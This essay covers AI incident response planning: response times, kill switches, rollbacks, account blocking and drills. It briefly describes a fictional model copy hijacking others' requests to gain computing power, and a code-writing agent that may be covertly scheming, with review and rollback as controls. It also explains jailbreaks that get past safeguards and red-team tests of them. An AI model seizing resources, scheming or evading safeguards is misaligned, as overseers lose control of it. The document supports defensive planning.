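# Incident response planning for high-priority AI risks: response times, kill switches and blocking users

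## What an incident response plan for AI must decide

An incident response plan sets out in advance what an organisation will do when one of its systems starts to cause harm. It covers who watches for trouble, who may order the system shut down, and what happens to the people who depend on it. Computer security teams have written such plans for decades, but the practice is newer for artificial intelligence. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, or someone's use of the system, causes harm or is about to.

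For every high-priority risk, Microsoft advises developers who build generative AI into Windows applications to "evaluate what will happen and how long it will take to respond" and to work out the response process. Developers should also be able to turn off the feature or the whole system, and to block users who misuse it.

Engineers usually call a prepared way to disable something quickly a kill switch. It may cover one feature, a model or an entire system. The most common small form is the feature flag, a setting that turns one function on or off while the software is running. Blocking means suspending or ending a person's access because of misuse. Microsoft's guidance is to have the switch ready for incidents that are "about to" happen as well as those that have happened, so somebody must have the authority to turn off a working product based on a forecast. The guidance does not specify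 who that should be or give a figure for an acceptable response time.

Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* has a longer list, meant for customers who build on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. It starts with phased delivery, in which a limited group gets the system first so that early faults reach few people. It then recommends a response plan, with an estimate of how long a response takes, and a rollback plan. Rolling back to an earlier version of a model or system disrupts users less than switching it off, provided the earlier version lacks the fault. When an unforeseen harm appears, the customer should block the offending prompts and responses as close to real time as possible, then investigate and build a lasting fix. For misuse, Microsoft suggests that customers consider blocking a person whose requests the safety filters frequently catch,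 and that they offer an appeal where appropriate. Without an appeal, a crime novelist could lose an account because the filters wrongly flagged their requests.

The Windows guidance has the shorter list, but it is stricter on timing. The Azure list includes a question about how long a response to an incident takes, and the Windows list repeats that question for each high-priority risk. This is more work, but it seems right, because a team has less time to respond to a leak of medical records than to a run of tasteless jokes.

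There are many intermediate steps between blocking one account and shutting everything down. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists them for developers of the most capable models. A developer can cap the number of prompts per hour, filter outputs, reduce how much text a model can process at once, cut its access to outside tools such as a web browser, or forbid its use in high-stakes settings. It can also restrict everyone except approved customers.

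### Which risks come first

No team can prepare all of this for every conceivable harm, so the plan needs a ranking. Microsoft has its Azure customers list the harms their own system could cause and rank them by severity and frequency. Severity depends on who is harmed, how, and whether the harm can be undone. Errors in summaries of doctors' notes, for example, rank higher than the same errors in summaries of online articles. Testers then attack the system, starting with the harms at the top of the list, and measure how often each one occurs and how serious it is. Their results change the ranking. A high-priority risk is therefore a possible harm that an organisation currently ranks near the top for severity and likelihood.

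The phrase also appears in *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Microsoft aligns its Windows guidance with this framework. NIST wants organisations to plan and document their responses to the risks they consider high priority. It ranks risks by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods". The last criterion is awkward because a grave harm that nobody knows how to stop could be ranked lower for that reason.

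Microsoft says on its security blog that a severity scale can guide judgement but cannot replace it, because the same technical failure can differ in severity, as when an AI gives inaccurate medical information rather than inaccurate trivia answers.

### The three parts of response time

Response time runs from the start of the harm to its containment. Containment means that further harm has stopped, whether or not anyone knows the cause or has repaired it. The total is a sum:

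response time = detection time + decision time + execution time

Detection time ends when a responsible person learns of the harm or an automatic monitor detects it. Decision time runs from then until an authorized person orders an action or an authorized rule triggers one. Execution time runs from that point until the action has taken effect everywhere.

A hypothetical case in O'Brien and colleagues shows how differently the three can behave. At 1 a.m., a week after its release, a language model starts giving answers unrelated to the questions. One copy of the model, which a user has set to work on an antiviral drug, is hijacking other people's requests to gain computing power. About 15% of answers are wrong during the first hour, and the share rises to about 30% over the next. Only one wrong answer in ten reaches a person who can mark it as unsatisfactory, and the rest go to other software.

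The developer in the story has a circuit breaker, a kill switch that trips automatically when a measured quantity passes a limit. Here the limit is 3% of answers marked unsatisfactory. If users marked only wrong answers, and marked 1.5% of all answers when 15% were wrong, then at that rate the breaker would not trip until nearly a third of all answers were wrong, close to 3 a.m.

The developer decided in advance what happens when the breaker trips, so that decision takes no time. But the breaker doesn't cut off a short list of essential customers, and they keep receiving wrong answers while the security staff work out what is happening, which takes them until 5 a.m. The chief executive and the head of information security are asleep, so the team leader consults the written plan and orders a full shutdown without them.

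The case is fictional and gives no evidence about real response times, but it shows that delays at each stage have a different remedy. A better signal would have shortened detection, and written authority for the team leader shortened the decision. A kill switch shortens only execution, so one that works within a second is of little use to a company that hears of the problem two days late. Microsoft warns that many organisations have not set up their AI systems to record odd patterns of output or sudden rises in user reports, and may first learn of an incident from social media or customer complaints. Privacy protections also make incidents harder to investigate, because a system that logs little and deletes it soon leaves a thin record of what users saw. A company has to decide how to balance privacy against the needs of investigators before an incident begins.

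Containment can also come too late to prevent harm. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who designs a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Disabling the user's account can quickly contain the incident, unless the user has already circulated the design. In that case, the developer can still tighten access to stop others from designing such pathogens with the model, but it cannot recall the design.

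Shutting down an AI system can also harm people. If a model supports an emergency service, losing it suddenly may be more dangerous than leaving the fault in place, so the plan must name a fallback for users while the feature is off, such as an older model, a fixed reply or a human being. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to require customers in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes fields to have fallbacks. They also want developers to contact those customers first when a shutdown happens.

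### Where AI departs from ordinary software

When conventional software fails, engineers replay the input to reproduce the failure, then find and correct the defect. Microsoft argues that this process does not work for AI, because a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow.

Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and normally picks among them partly at random. But answers still vary when operators set the randomness to zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to the way computers round numbers, which makes results depend on the order of operations. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to a one followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it does the subtraction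 first. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. How busy the service is can therefore slightly change the calculations behind one person's answer, which is sometimes enough to change a word and the text that follows it.

*GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, reports that the lab obtained 80 different answers from 1,000 identical runs with randomness set to zero. When the lab used calculations whose results did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. This fix reduces the system's throughput by roughly a third, and services that offer models over the internet do not currently guarantee repeatable answers. A company that rents its model from such a service may therefore be unable to reproduce an output that a customer has complained about. A larger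 difficulty would remain even with perfect repeatability, because a slightly reworded prompt is a new input.

Microsoft also stresses that AI incidents differ in speed, because a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. Other software can also do damage quickly. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a fault in its trading software. Generative AI also adds more varied harms. Security teams traditionally sort incidents by whether somebody exposed data, altered it or made a system unavailable, but abuse aimed at an ethnic group or instructions for a weapon don't fit neatly into any of these categories.

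Investigators may also fail to find a single cause, because bad behaviour can arise from a combination of the training data, later adjustments to the model, the documents it retrieved and what the user typed. Microsoft advises teams to stop the harm before they investigate it, and to act on a partial explanation rather than wait for a complete one.

Repairs have the same uncertainty. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering what it writes. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards. Blocking one known jailbreak is quick, but attackers rephrase it, so Microsoft regards lists of forbidden inputs as a stopgap.

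A team cannot prove that a repair works with one clean test. If a fault survives in one answer out of every thousand, a hundred independent test runs would miss it about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), and a team would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A service that answers a million such prompts a day would produce a thousand bad answers. Microsoft's responders therefore work in stages, from quick restrictions in the first hour to slower repairs at the source, and keep watching the system after each stage.

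### Who can stop what

An incident response plan can rely only on controls the organisation has. A developer makes the model, and a deployer builds it into a product or uses it in its own work. One company may do both, but often a bank or a software firm deploys a model that runs on someone else's servers.

In that arrangement, the developer can retrain the model, add filters, return to an earlier version or withdraw the model for everyone at once. Withdrawal affects every product built on the model and may break them all. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to reserve the right in their contracts to restrict access, and to write exceptions into any promise of continuous service, so that they are not under contractual pressure to restore a dangerous model. The deployer can switch off its own feature, use a substitute and block its own users, but it cannot repair the underlying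 model.

Blocking someone who misuses an AI model may require cooperation between the model's developer and the deployer, the company that offers the model in its product. The developer can readily identify the deployer, its paying customer, but the deployer's users are harder for it to identify. Unless the two companies have agreed to share data, the developer may have to either tolerate one abusive user or cut off the deployer entirely.

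All this assumes that the model stays on servers its developer controls. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, states that nobody can recall all the copies. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which hinders casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere or keep one at home. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people may not adopt it, and malicious users can retrain their own copies to remove the safeguards.

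Some control remains after a developer publishes a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the power to limit access and monitor use as passing from the developer to deployers and hosting sites. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can still turn off its own copy, and doesn't risk a supplier turning it off without warning. Cloud companies also have some control, because most large-scale use of AI runs on their machines. The developer, though, has to carry out most of its plan before publishing the weights. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework, let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model first and published the full weights only after completing safety evaluations.

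Evidence on whether such preparations limit harm comes from mathematical models, written guidance, law, experiments, engineers' post-mortems, case histories, companies' figures on blocked accounts, and surveys. None of these is enough on its own. Models depend on their assumptions, guidance and law set out what should be done but do not show whether it works, and experiments are simpler than real emergencies. The other sources rely largely on what organisations choose to disclose about themselves.

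## Rating risks by harm and response time

A team that has ranked its risks by severity and likelihood knows which ones to fear, but not how quickly it must be able to stop them. A simple model brings in time. If a fault does harm at a steady rate until somebody contains it, then

harm in an incident = harm per hour × (detection time + decision time + execution time)

The team can compare different kinds of incidents by multiplying the result by a severity weight. The table applies the model to three invented incidents: an image tool that makes abusive pictures, a health assistant that gives dangerous answers, and a software agent that pays a company's bills incorrectly.

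| Incident | Rate of harm | Detection | Decision | Execution | Harms before containment | Severity weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: image tool | 200 an hour | 6 h | 2 h | 15 min | 1,650 | 1 | 1,650 |
| B: health assistant | 3 an hour | 72 h | 8 h | 4 h | 252 | 20 | 5,040 |
| C: payment agent | 40 a minute | 10 min | 15 min | 5 min | 1,200 | 2 | 2,400 |

By number of harms, the image tool comes first and the health assistant a distant last. The weights reverse the order completely.

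The model is also useful for deciding what to improve. In A, halving the execution time, perhaps with a better kill switch, saves 25 pictures, while halving the detection time saves 600. In C, even if the staff noticed the fault at once and had a switch that worked instantly, their 15 minutes of deliberation would let through 600 wrong payments, so only an automatic stop is fast enough.

### Choosing the severity weights

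B outranks C only if a dangerous answer counts for more than about 9.5 abusive pictures (2,400 ÷ 252). A team that chose a weight of 8 instead of 20 would work on the payment agent first, and it is hard to see what evidence could show which weight is right.

*AI Harmonics* (2025), a method for assessing AI risks, avoids the problem by ranking the harms to different groups of people by severity, without exact weights. A ranking is easier to defend than numbers, but it is less useful here because a team can't multiply by it to work out whether 252 dangerous answers are worse than 1,200 wrong payments.

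A single weight also leaves out which kinds of harm an incident caused. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) draws on an MIT incident tracker that rates severity from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy. Direct, indirect and inferred harms are rated separately, so each incident has 30 ratings. Anyone who reduces these to one number has to decide how much a loss of privacy should count relative to a physical injury.

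Weighting incidents by severity can change the conclusion about a trend. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the number of incidents involving autonomous vehicles had levelled off, but the severity-weighted number seemed to be rising. The evidence for the rise is weak (p = 0.078), and the severity measure was a stand-in taken from ratings of national security impact. The paper recommends validated scales, such as those already used for injuries in road crashes.

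Some developers put time into the score itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The result runs from 1 to 64. The company got zero in the evaluation for defining its method, because it was unclear how each component is scored. Adding the components is also a problem, because a sudden, brief harm can get the same total as a slow, lasting one, even though the sudden harm needs an automatic stop and the slow one needs better monitoring.

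A draft scale that Anthropic published in 2026 for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks accounts for time more carefully. Two of its four axes measure what an attacker gains, based on how far the jailbreak takes them beyond existing tools and how many kinds of attack it works for. The other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm, based on how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack and how easily an attacker could find it. Raters add the four scores to reach a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. They can then raise the level if a fix is unlikely soon, but they cannot lower it.

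The rating also depends on what other available tools can do. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak is serious in December 2021, when the scenario assumes that no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output rates zero. A severity weight therefore needs a date and a review. A team that used such a scale in the harm-rate model would also have to avoid counting speed twice, once in the weight and again in the hours.

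### What the harm-rate model leaves out

The model estimates how bad an incident would be if it happened, and has no term for how often it happens. Brown, in *Know thy enemy*, describes how Google engineers who advise cloud customers on reliability came to include one. They first sorted risks into a grid of likelihood against impact. Most landed in the same box, "common, damaging", and the grid gave no answer on whether a rare catastrophe should come before a frequent nuisance. The engineers replaced it with an expected loss for each year:

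(time to detect + time to repair) × incidents per year × share of users affected

Suppose the teams in the invented example expect A twice a year, C once a year and B once every four years. The yearly scores are then 3,300 for A, 2,400 for C and 1,260 for B, which puts A, the image tool, back on top. That order may be sensible for spending a repair budget, but it is a poor guide to how fast the response to B should be, because a patient who gets a dangerous answer is in just as much danger however rarely such answers occur.

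The steady rate is another simplification, because a trick for getting abusive pictures out of a tool spreads as people share it. If the rate in A started at 200 an hour and doubled every three hours, the total before containment would be about 4,960 instead of 1,650. Halving the detection time would then prevent about 2,900 pictures instead of 600, because the rate is highest in the last hours before containment.

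The model also leaves out what happens after containment. The pictures from A continue to circulate, but the company in C can probably recover some of its payments. A fuller model would add the harm that continues after containment and subtract any harm the organisation can reverse.

Some harms are unacceptable even once, and no response to them is quick enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a code-writing AI agent whose operators plan to shut it down if they confirm that it is scheming, meaning that it is covertly pursuing its own aims. By the time they confirm this, its code may already be in a product. The paper proposes requiring everything the agent writes to pass a review before it can go anywhere important. If the operators discover a problem later, turning off the agent isn't enough to contain it, so they also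 trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state, remove that work from every build and hold it for rechecking.

The estimates are also uncertain. If the rate of dangerous answers in B and the total time could each be off by a factor of three in either direction, the number of harms could be anywhere from 28 to 2,268. Brown recommends estimates that are likely to be within an order of magnitude of the correct value, and warns readers not to mistake a concrete number for a precise one. By that standard, the difference between A's score and C's is too small to be meaningful.

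A team with no incidents of its own can roughly estimate how often they happen from incidents elsewhere. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts harms in databases of news reports and gives the totals as ranges. It treats these totals as lower bounds because many harms never reach the news. It also estimates how much opportunity for harm there was, since ten wrong diagnoses in a thousand consultations is a much higher rate than ten in ten million.

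### A model for slow misuse

The harm-rate model assumes that harm begins as soon as something goes wrong, but some of the most serious misuse causes harm only after a delay. Someone using an AI model to help make a weapon may need months to finish it and does no damage until then, so the developer has time to act after its safeguards fail.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) quantifies that delay. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help novices cause large-scale harm. Each novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on an attempt.

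The model starts from a *time-cost curve*, which gives a novice's chance of success for each amount of time spent. The curve is low for a novice without the assistant and much higher for one using an assistant that answers everything. Safeguards slow the novice down, because some of the time goes to getting past them.

To measure how much the safeguards slow attackers down, the developer hires a red team to try to defeat them. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each team member gets the assistant to fulfil and how long it takes. Each reply scores between 0 (no help) and 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's). The developer then adds the delay that account bans would cause, which it measures in a separate test. The result is a curve showing how much time an attacker needs to get a given number of requests fulfilled.

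The risk calculation then takes four lines:

uplift = R(post) − R(none)

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

R is the expected harm in a year. "None" stands for a world without the assistant, "pre" for the assistant without safeguards and "post" for the assistant with them. The variable a is the number of attempts a year, and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the time-cost curve, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral combines the two into the average chance of success across people who give up at different times.

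The last line uses the red team's results. A novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests to an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) days longer, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. E(r) varies from person to person because some are better at evasion or luckier.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a novice makes five requests a day with an unprotected assistant, and evading safeguards adds 0.3 days to each request. A hundred requests then take 50 days instead of 20. If 20 days with the unprotected assistant gives a 10% chance of success, reaching that chance with the protected assistant takes 50 days. In 20 days with the protected assistant, the novice can make only 40 requests, which would take eight days with the unprotected one and give a chance of, say, 3%.

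Suppose ten people try each year, and five give up after 20 days and five after 50. Their chances of success are 1% and 2% respectively without an assistant, and 10% and 25% with the unprotected one. The expected number of successes a year is 0.15 with no assistant, 1.75 with the unprotected assistant and 0.65 with the protected one. The yearly uplift is therefore 0.5 × D for the protected assistant, compared with 1.6 × D for the unprotected one.

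The paper's formula for R(none) has a misprint. It uses the curve for the unprotected assistant instead of the curve without any assistant, which the definitions call for. With the formula as printed, the uplift in this example would be 0.65 − 1.75 = −1.1, and releasing the assistant would appear to prevent about one catastrophe a year.

The model assumes a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over the year and independent of one another. It also assumes that the assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. That looks hard to do for independence, because a jailbreak that one person posts online helps everybody.

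### What happens when the safeguards fail

Clymer and colleagues then use the model to estimate how long a developer has to respond. They simulate a deployment in which novices begin their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, someone releases a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the assistant answer any request as if it had no safeguards. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace possible without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues run the simulation many times and combine the results into a curve of risk over time.

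Before the jailbreak, the risk settles at a low level. Afterwards it rises gradually to a higher level, because novices need time to become experts even with an unprotected assistant. In the published run, the risk crosses the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The hypothetical developer's promise to correct a dangerous deployment within one month is therefore sufficient. The developer would do this by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant.

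Both figures are illustrative. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, and the three months come from example settings in what they describe as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak leaves the number of attempts unchanged. This seems optimistic, since news of a working jailbreak could lead more people to try, and the risk would then reach the threshold sooner.

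The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the month starts only when the developer identifies the rising risk. A developer that uses its whole month therefore has at most two months to notice the risk. For this reason, the hypothetical developer's red team keeps working after release, searching social media and black markets for jailbreaks as a misuser would.

The argument depends on misuse being slow. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be far too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave fast-moving threats for future work, though those are the threats for which a response plan matters most.

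### Comparing the time allowed with the time needed

Under both models, an organisation compares how long it has before the harm becomes unacceptable with how long its response takes. If the company in C could tolerate 100 wrong payments, it would have two and a half minutes to respond, but its response takes 30 minutes.

Chemical plants have used this test for years. Bridges, who runs a process-safety consultancy, describes it in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (2017) for operators who must act on an alarm. If detection, decision and execution together take longer than the maximum time allowed, the plant may not count the operator as a protection. It then has to redesign the response, change the system to reduce the risk, or install something faster than a person.

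Bridges allows five minutes to decide how to respond to an unmistakable alarm in a simple process, with staff always present and a troubleshooting guide to hand, and ten minutes if the operator has to diagnose the cause. Older data from nuclear control rooms suggest a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within ten minutes and 99% within 40. In C, the payment agent would make 200 wrong payments during the five minutes that Bridges allows for the easiest decision. If the fault is new to the operator, as it would be in many AI incidents, Bridges gives no decision time and no credit for the response.

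A common rule for automatic safety systems is that the response should take less than half the time available. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls this rule somewhat arbitrary. Responses slow down with age as valves stick and sensors clog, and Dearden calculates that a 50% margin is enough for a system that gets about 7% slower every year for ten years. Dearden suggests estimating the slowdown for each kind of equipment and testing it, for instance after three, six and twelve months. An incident plan can age in a similar way, as people who knew it leave and the phone numbers in it go out of date.

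The time available for a response is often harder to determine than the time the response needs. Carmakers must know the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazard, but *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports that while they can record exactly when a fault occurs, they rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. The problem is worse for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists two unsolved questions: when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

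An organisation can sometimes give itself more time to respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the comparison to AI development as a whole, where important changes to deployed systems may come faster than anyone can assess them and respond. The paper points out that this would not prove that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover a change and a developer can postpone the release until its response is ready. A company that can't stop its payment agent within two and a half minutes could likewise limit it to one payment a minute, and would then have 100 minutes to stop it.

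### Estimating response times in advance

Most organisations have had few serious AI incidents, so they have to estimate their response times before they can measure them. Bridges lists four methods, from weakest to strongest: expert judgement, generic industry data, calculation, and data from the site, including drills.

Expert judgement means asking people who do the work. Bridges wants at least two senior operators and one senior engineer to estimate how long a response takes to carry out. Their estimate is not enough if the operator has less than 15 minutes, has no explicit instructions, needs other people's help, or gets no sign that the action has worked. An AI incident could easily meet all four conditions.

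An organisation's own outages are a better starting point for estimating response times than opinion. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022) explains how Google's reliability engineers make these estimates. They begin with the past year's incidents and then adjust for known weaknesses. Logs that arrive five minutes late delay every alert that relies on them by five minutes. If frequent false alarms have made staff slow to check alerts, the engineers might add half an hour to the detection time. Missing instructions lengthen the repair time. After each new incident, they replace their guesses with the actual times. For an AI system, the estimate should measure the time to containment rather than repair.

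Decision time is easy to underestimate because it includes working out whether there is an incident. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), AI companies may have to consult outside specialists to determine this. Teams can do much of this work beforehand. Microsoft says that every question a team answers before an incident, such as who is in charge and who needs to know, saves time during one.

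Generic data for AI are scarce, but *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 with incidents in its other cloud services. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, against 13.7% of the others. The AI incidents also took longer to mitigate, at 1.12 units of time on average against 0.65. Company policy kept the real durations secret, so readers can't convert the units into hours. But a company that knows how long its ordinary outages last could, as a first guess, multiply by 1.7 for its AI services.

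It would be a crude guess. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and their monitoring may have improved since. Most of the serious incidents were failed deployments or slow or unavailable services. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including the 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. These bad-output incidents most resemble A and B, and they may take longer to detect because, as Chen and colleagues note, users often have to report bad output themselves.

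The study also found that engineers mitigated incidents faster when a monitor raised the alarm or a troubleshooting guide existed. Both probably help, but engineers tend to write guides for familiar problems, which are quicker to solve anyway. Writing more guides would therefore probably save less time than the difference the study found.

Automatic responses need time estimates too, because they aren't instant. *AIR* (2026), which describes a system for handling incidents while an AI agent is working, measured how long the system took to confirm an incident and how long it took to contain and undo it. Containing and undoing an incident typically took about as long as the agent's own work on the task. That is still far shorter than ordinary security breaches, which, according to the paper, often last days to months.

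A single average is a poor summary of response times, whatever their source. If a company contained nine incidents in an hour each and a tenth in 41 hours, the average would be five hours, which describes none of them. Averages can also mislead over time. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) simulated monthly average repair times, each from 25 incidents, with the underlying odds held constant. The averages began below five minutes, jumped to about twelve in the third month and then improved for months. A manager would have seen a setback and a recovery, though the changes were due only to chance. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, reached a similar conclusion at Google through simulation and statistical analysis. In a 2025 talk, de Vesine and Luck, of the monitoring company Datadog, warned that average recovery times create perverse incentives as well as false insights.

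How often the response would be too slow is the useful number to compare with the time allowed. If the threat in the ten-incident example allows four hours, the company would seem to fail every time, judging by the average, but it failed only once in ten. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the harm.

Drills are the most direct way to find out whether people can respond in time. In the method Bridges prefers, an operator faces a simulated alarm and must give the right response within the time allowed. A correct response that comes too late is a failure. The response counts as a protection only if it succeeds at least nine times out of ten. Testing every operator on every response once a year would take 2,600 tests at a chemical plant with 20 operators and 130 such responses. But a few drills are not enough to show that a team is reliable, because it would need 29 successes in a row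 to be 95% confident that it fails less than one time in ten (0.9^29 ≈ 0.05). Clymer and colleagues also recommend drills before release, so that a developer can be confident it will meet its own deadline.

Drills usually begin with the alarm, so they measure decision and execution but not detection. Past incidents fill only part of that gap, because a company has detection times only for the incidents it detected. Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers and deployers may be unable to detect harms spread thinly over many people, and that AI, unlike mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for recording near misses. Detection times taken from the records are therefore likely to be too short. Detection is also the largest part of the total response time in A and B.

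## How written guidance organises the response

Most published advice on responding to AI incidents adapts methods from computer security. It is a good record of what practitioners think works, but hardly any of it compares teams that followed the advice with teams that did not. Microsoft describes its principles for responders as tested and effective but gives no figures from its own incidents.

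The basic sequence for incident response predates the AI guidance. NIST's 2012 guide to computer security incidents, as Gruetzemacher (2026) summarises it in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, starts with preparation, moves through detection and analysis to containment, eradication and recovery, and ends with a review. NIST replaced the guide in 2025, but Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* still refers readers to the 2012 version for their exercises. NIST's separate guidance on AI risk, in a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, covers how to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose results do not match their intended use. A company has to combine this guidance with the incident response sequence itself.

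### Raising the alarm

In the process that O'Brien and colleagues describe, analysts first check whether an alert is a false alarm or a harmless event, such as an approved security test. If it is neither, they pass it to the director of the security operations centre, the team that watches for threats around the clock. The director can take it to the head of information security or call an emergency meeting. Each escalation adds to the decision time, so the plan should state who may declare an incident and start the response.

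Microsoft wants staff to raise concerns early without fear of punishment, because escalating unnecessarily does little harm and escalating late can do a lot. That reasoning seems right for reporting a concern but less clearly right for acting on one, since switching off a working feature also hurts people.

Some companies let junior staff halt production or sales. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line, and Amazon's version, which lets customer service staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. They do not recommend how AI companies should divide this authority. One compromise would be to let anyone on duty apply a small, reversible restriction, such as reducing the limit on requests, and to reserve a full shutdown for someone senior.

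Whoever receives the alarm also has to classify it. Microsoft recommends adding categories that ordinary security teams lack, including harmful content, manipulation of the model and exposure of its training data. Without them, staff file such cases under "other" and miss how serious they are. But more categories make sorting harder, and Microsoft acknowledges that they will cause confusion if staff are not trained to use them.

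### Who is in command

Microsoft puts one person, the incident commander, in charge of the response. The commander gathers advice from specialists and doesn't need to be the best engineer involved, as long as everyone knows who makes the decisions.

Some AI developers say they assign leaders for incident response and keep staff on call. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, includes companies' survey answers. Z.AI reported a named incident commander and a 24/7 duty roster, and OpenAI reported response leads and on-call rotations across its teams.

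OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most severe risks, also uses a committee. Under the policy's "fast-track" clause, the Safety Advisory Group can urgently process a report of a fast-developing danger while the group's chair coordinates an immediate reaction with the company's leadership. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that the clause covers who talks to whom but does not specify any action against the risk itself.

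A committee can reasonably decide whether a model's new abilities make it too dangerous to sell, but it is poorly suited to deciding at 3 a.m. whether to turn off a feature that is giving out dangerous medical advice. A company could have the commander contain the harm and let the committee decide when to restore the service. O'Brien and colleagues add that the plan needs a chain of command for when the top decision-makers cannot be reached, which matters even more if a group makes the decision.

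### From the first hour to the final repair

Microsoft divides the response to a declared incident into three stages. In the first hour, responders try to reduce ongoing harm by blocking inputs known to cause it, turning on content filters or restricting access. Over the first 24 hours, they extend these measures to related variants, which requires automated analysis because there may be thousands of related items to check. Repairs at the source, such as retraining a filter or adjusting the model, take days or weeks. Each stage needs an owner, written conditions for starting and finishing, and triggers for calling in someone more senior.

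Suppose the health assistant from the earlier example starts recommending a dangerous dose of a painkiller. In the first hour, the team could block questions about that drug. Over the next day, it could search for reworded questions and check whether the assistant makes the same mistake with similar drugs. It might then spend two weeks correcting the medical documents the assistant consults.

Microsoft also gives a test that a company can check in advance. The company must be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the cause. This is useful because it forces the company to build a switch that works without a diagnosis. But the clock starts at declaration, so a team can pass by declaring late. The image tool in the earlier example had produced abusive pictures for eight hours before anyone ordered it stopped. If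 the team declared the incident only then, its 15-minute switch would still pass the test.

An hour is also too long for some systems. At 40 wrong payments a minute, the payment agent would make another 2,400 before its owner exceeded the limit.

Microsoft puts containment first but wants the investigation to run in parallel. O'Brien and colleagues mention an exception from ordinary security work, where defenders sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to learn who it is and what it wants. That can make sense with a spy who is quietly reading files, but it is much harder to justify when a model is giving out instructions for a weapon, because the harm continues while the defenders watch.

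Responders also have to tell people what is happening. Microsoft advises them to separate what they know from what they suspect, and to explain what they are doing about the incident. It reasons that people can tolerate a problem, but not uncertainty about whether anyone is in control. O'Brien and colleagues want the developer to alert government agencies and other AI companies too, since similar models may have the same weakness.

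The team keeps watching the system after each stage. Microsoft wants explicit criteria for ending this watch period but doesn't suggest a length. The right length depends on how quickly the fault would show up. If users of the health assistant had reported a dangerous answer once every three days on average, and the reports arrived at random, there would be a 37% chance of three days without a report even if the repair had done nothing (e^−1 ≈ 0.37). The team would need about nine days without a report to bring that chance down to 5% (e^−3 ≈ 0.05).

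In the last step, the company reviews the incident to find its cause and any gaps in the response plan. O'Brien and colleagues want the company to use the lessons to update the list of threats it prepares for.

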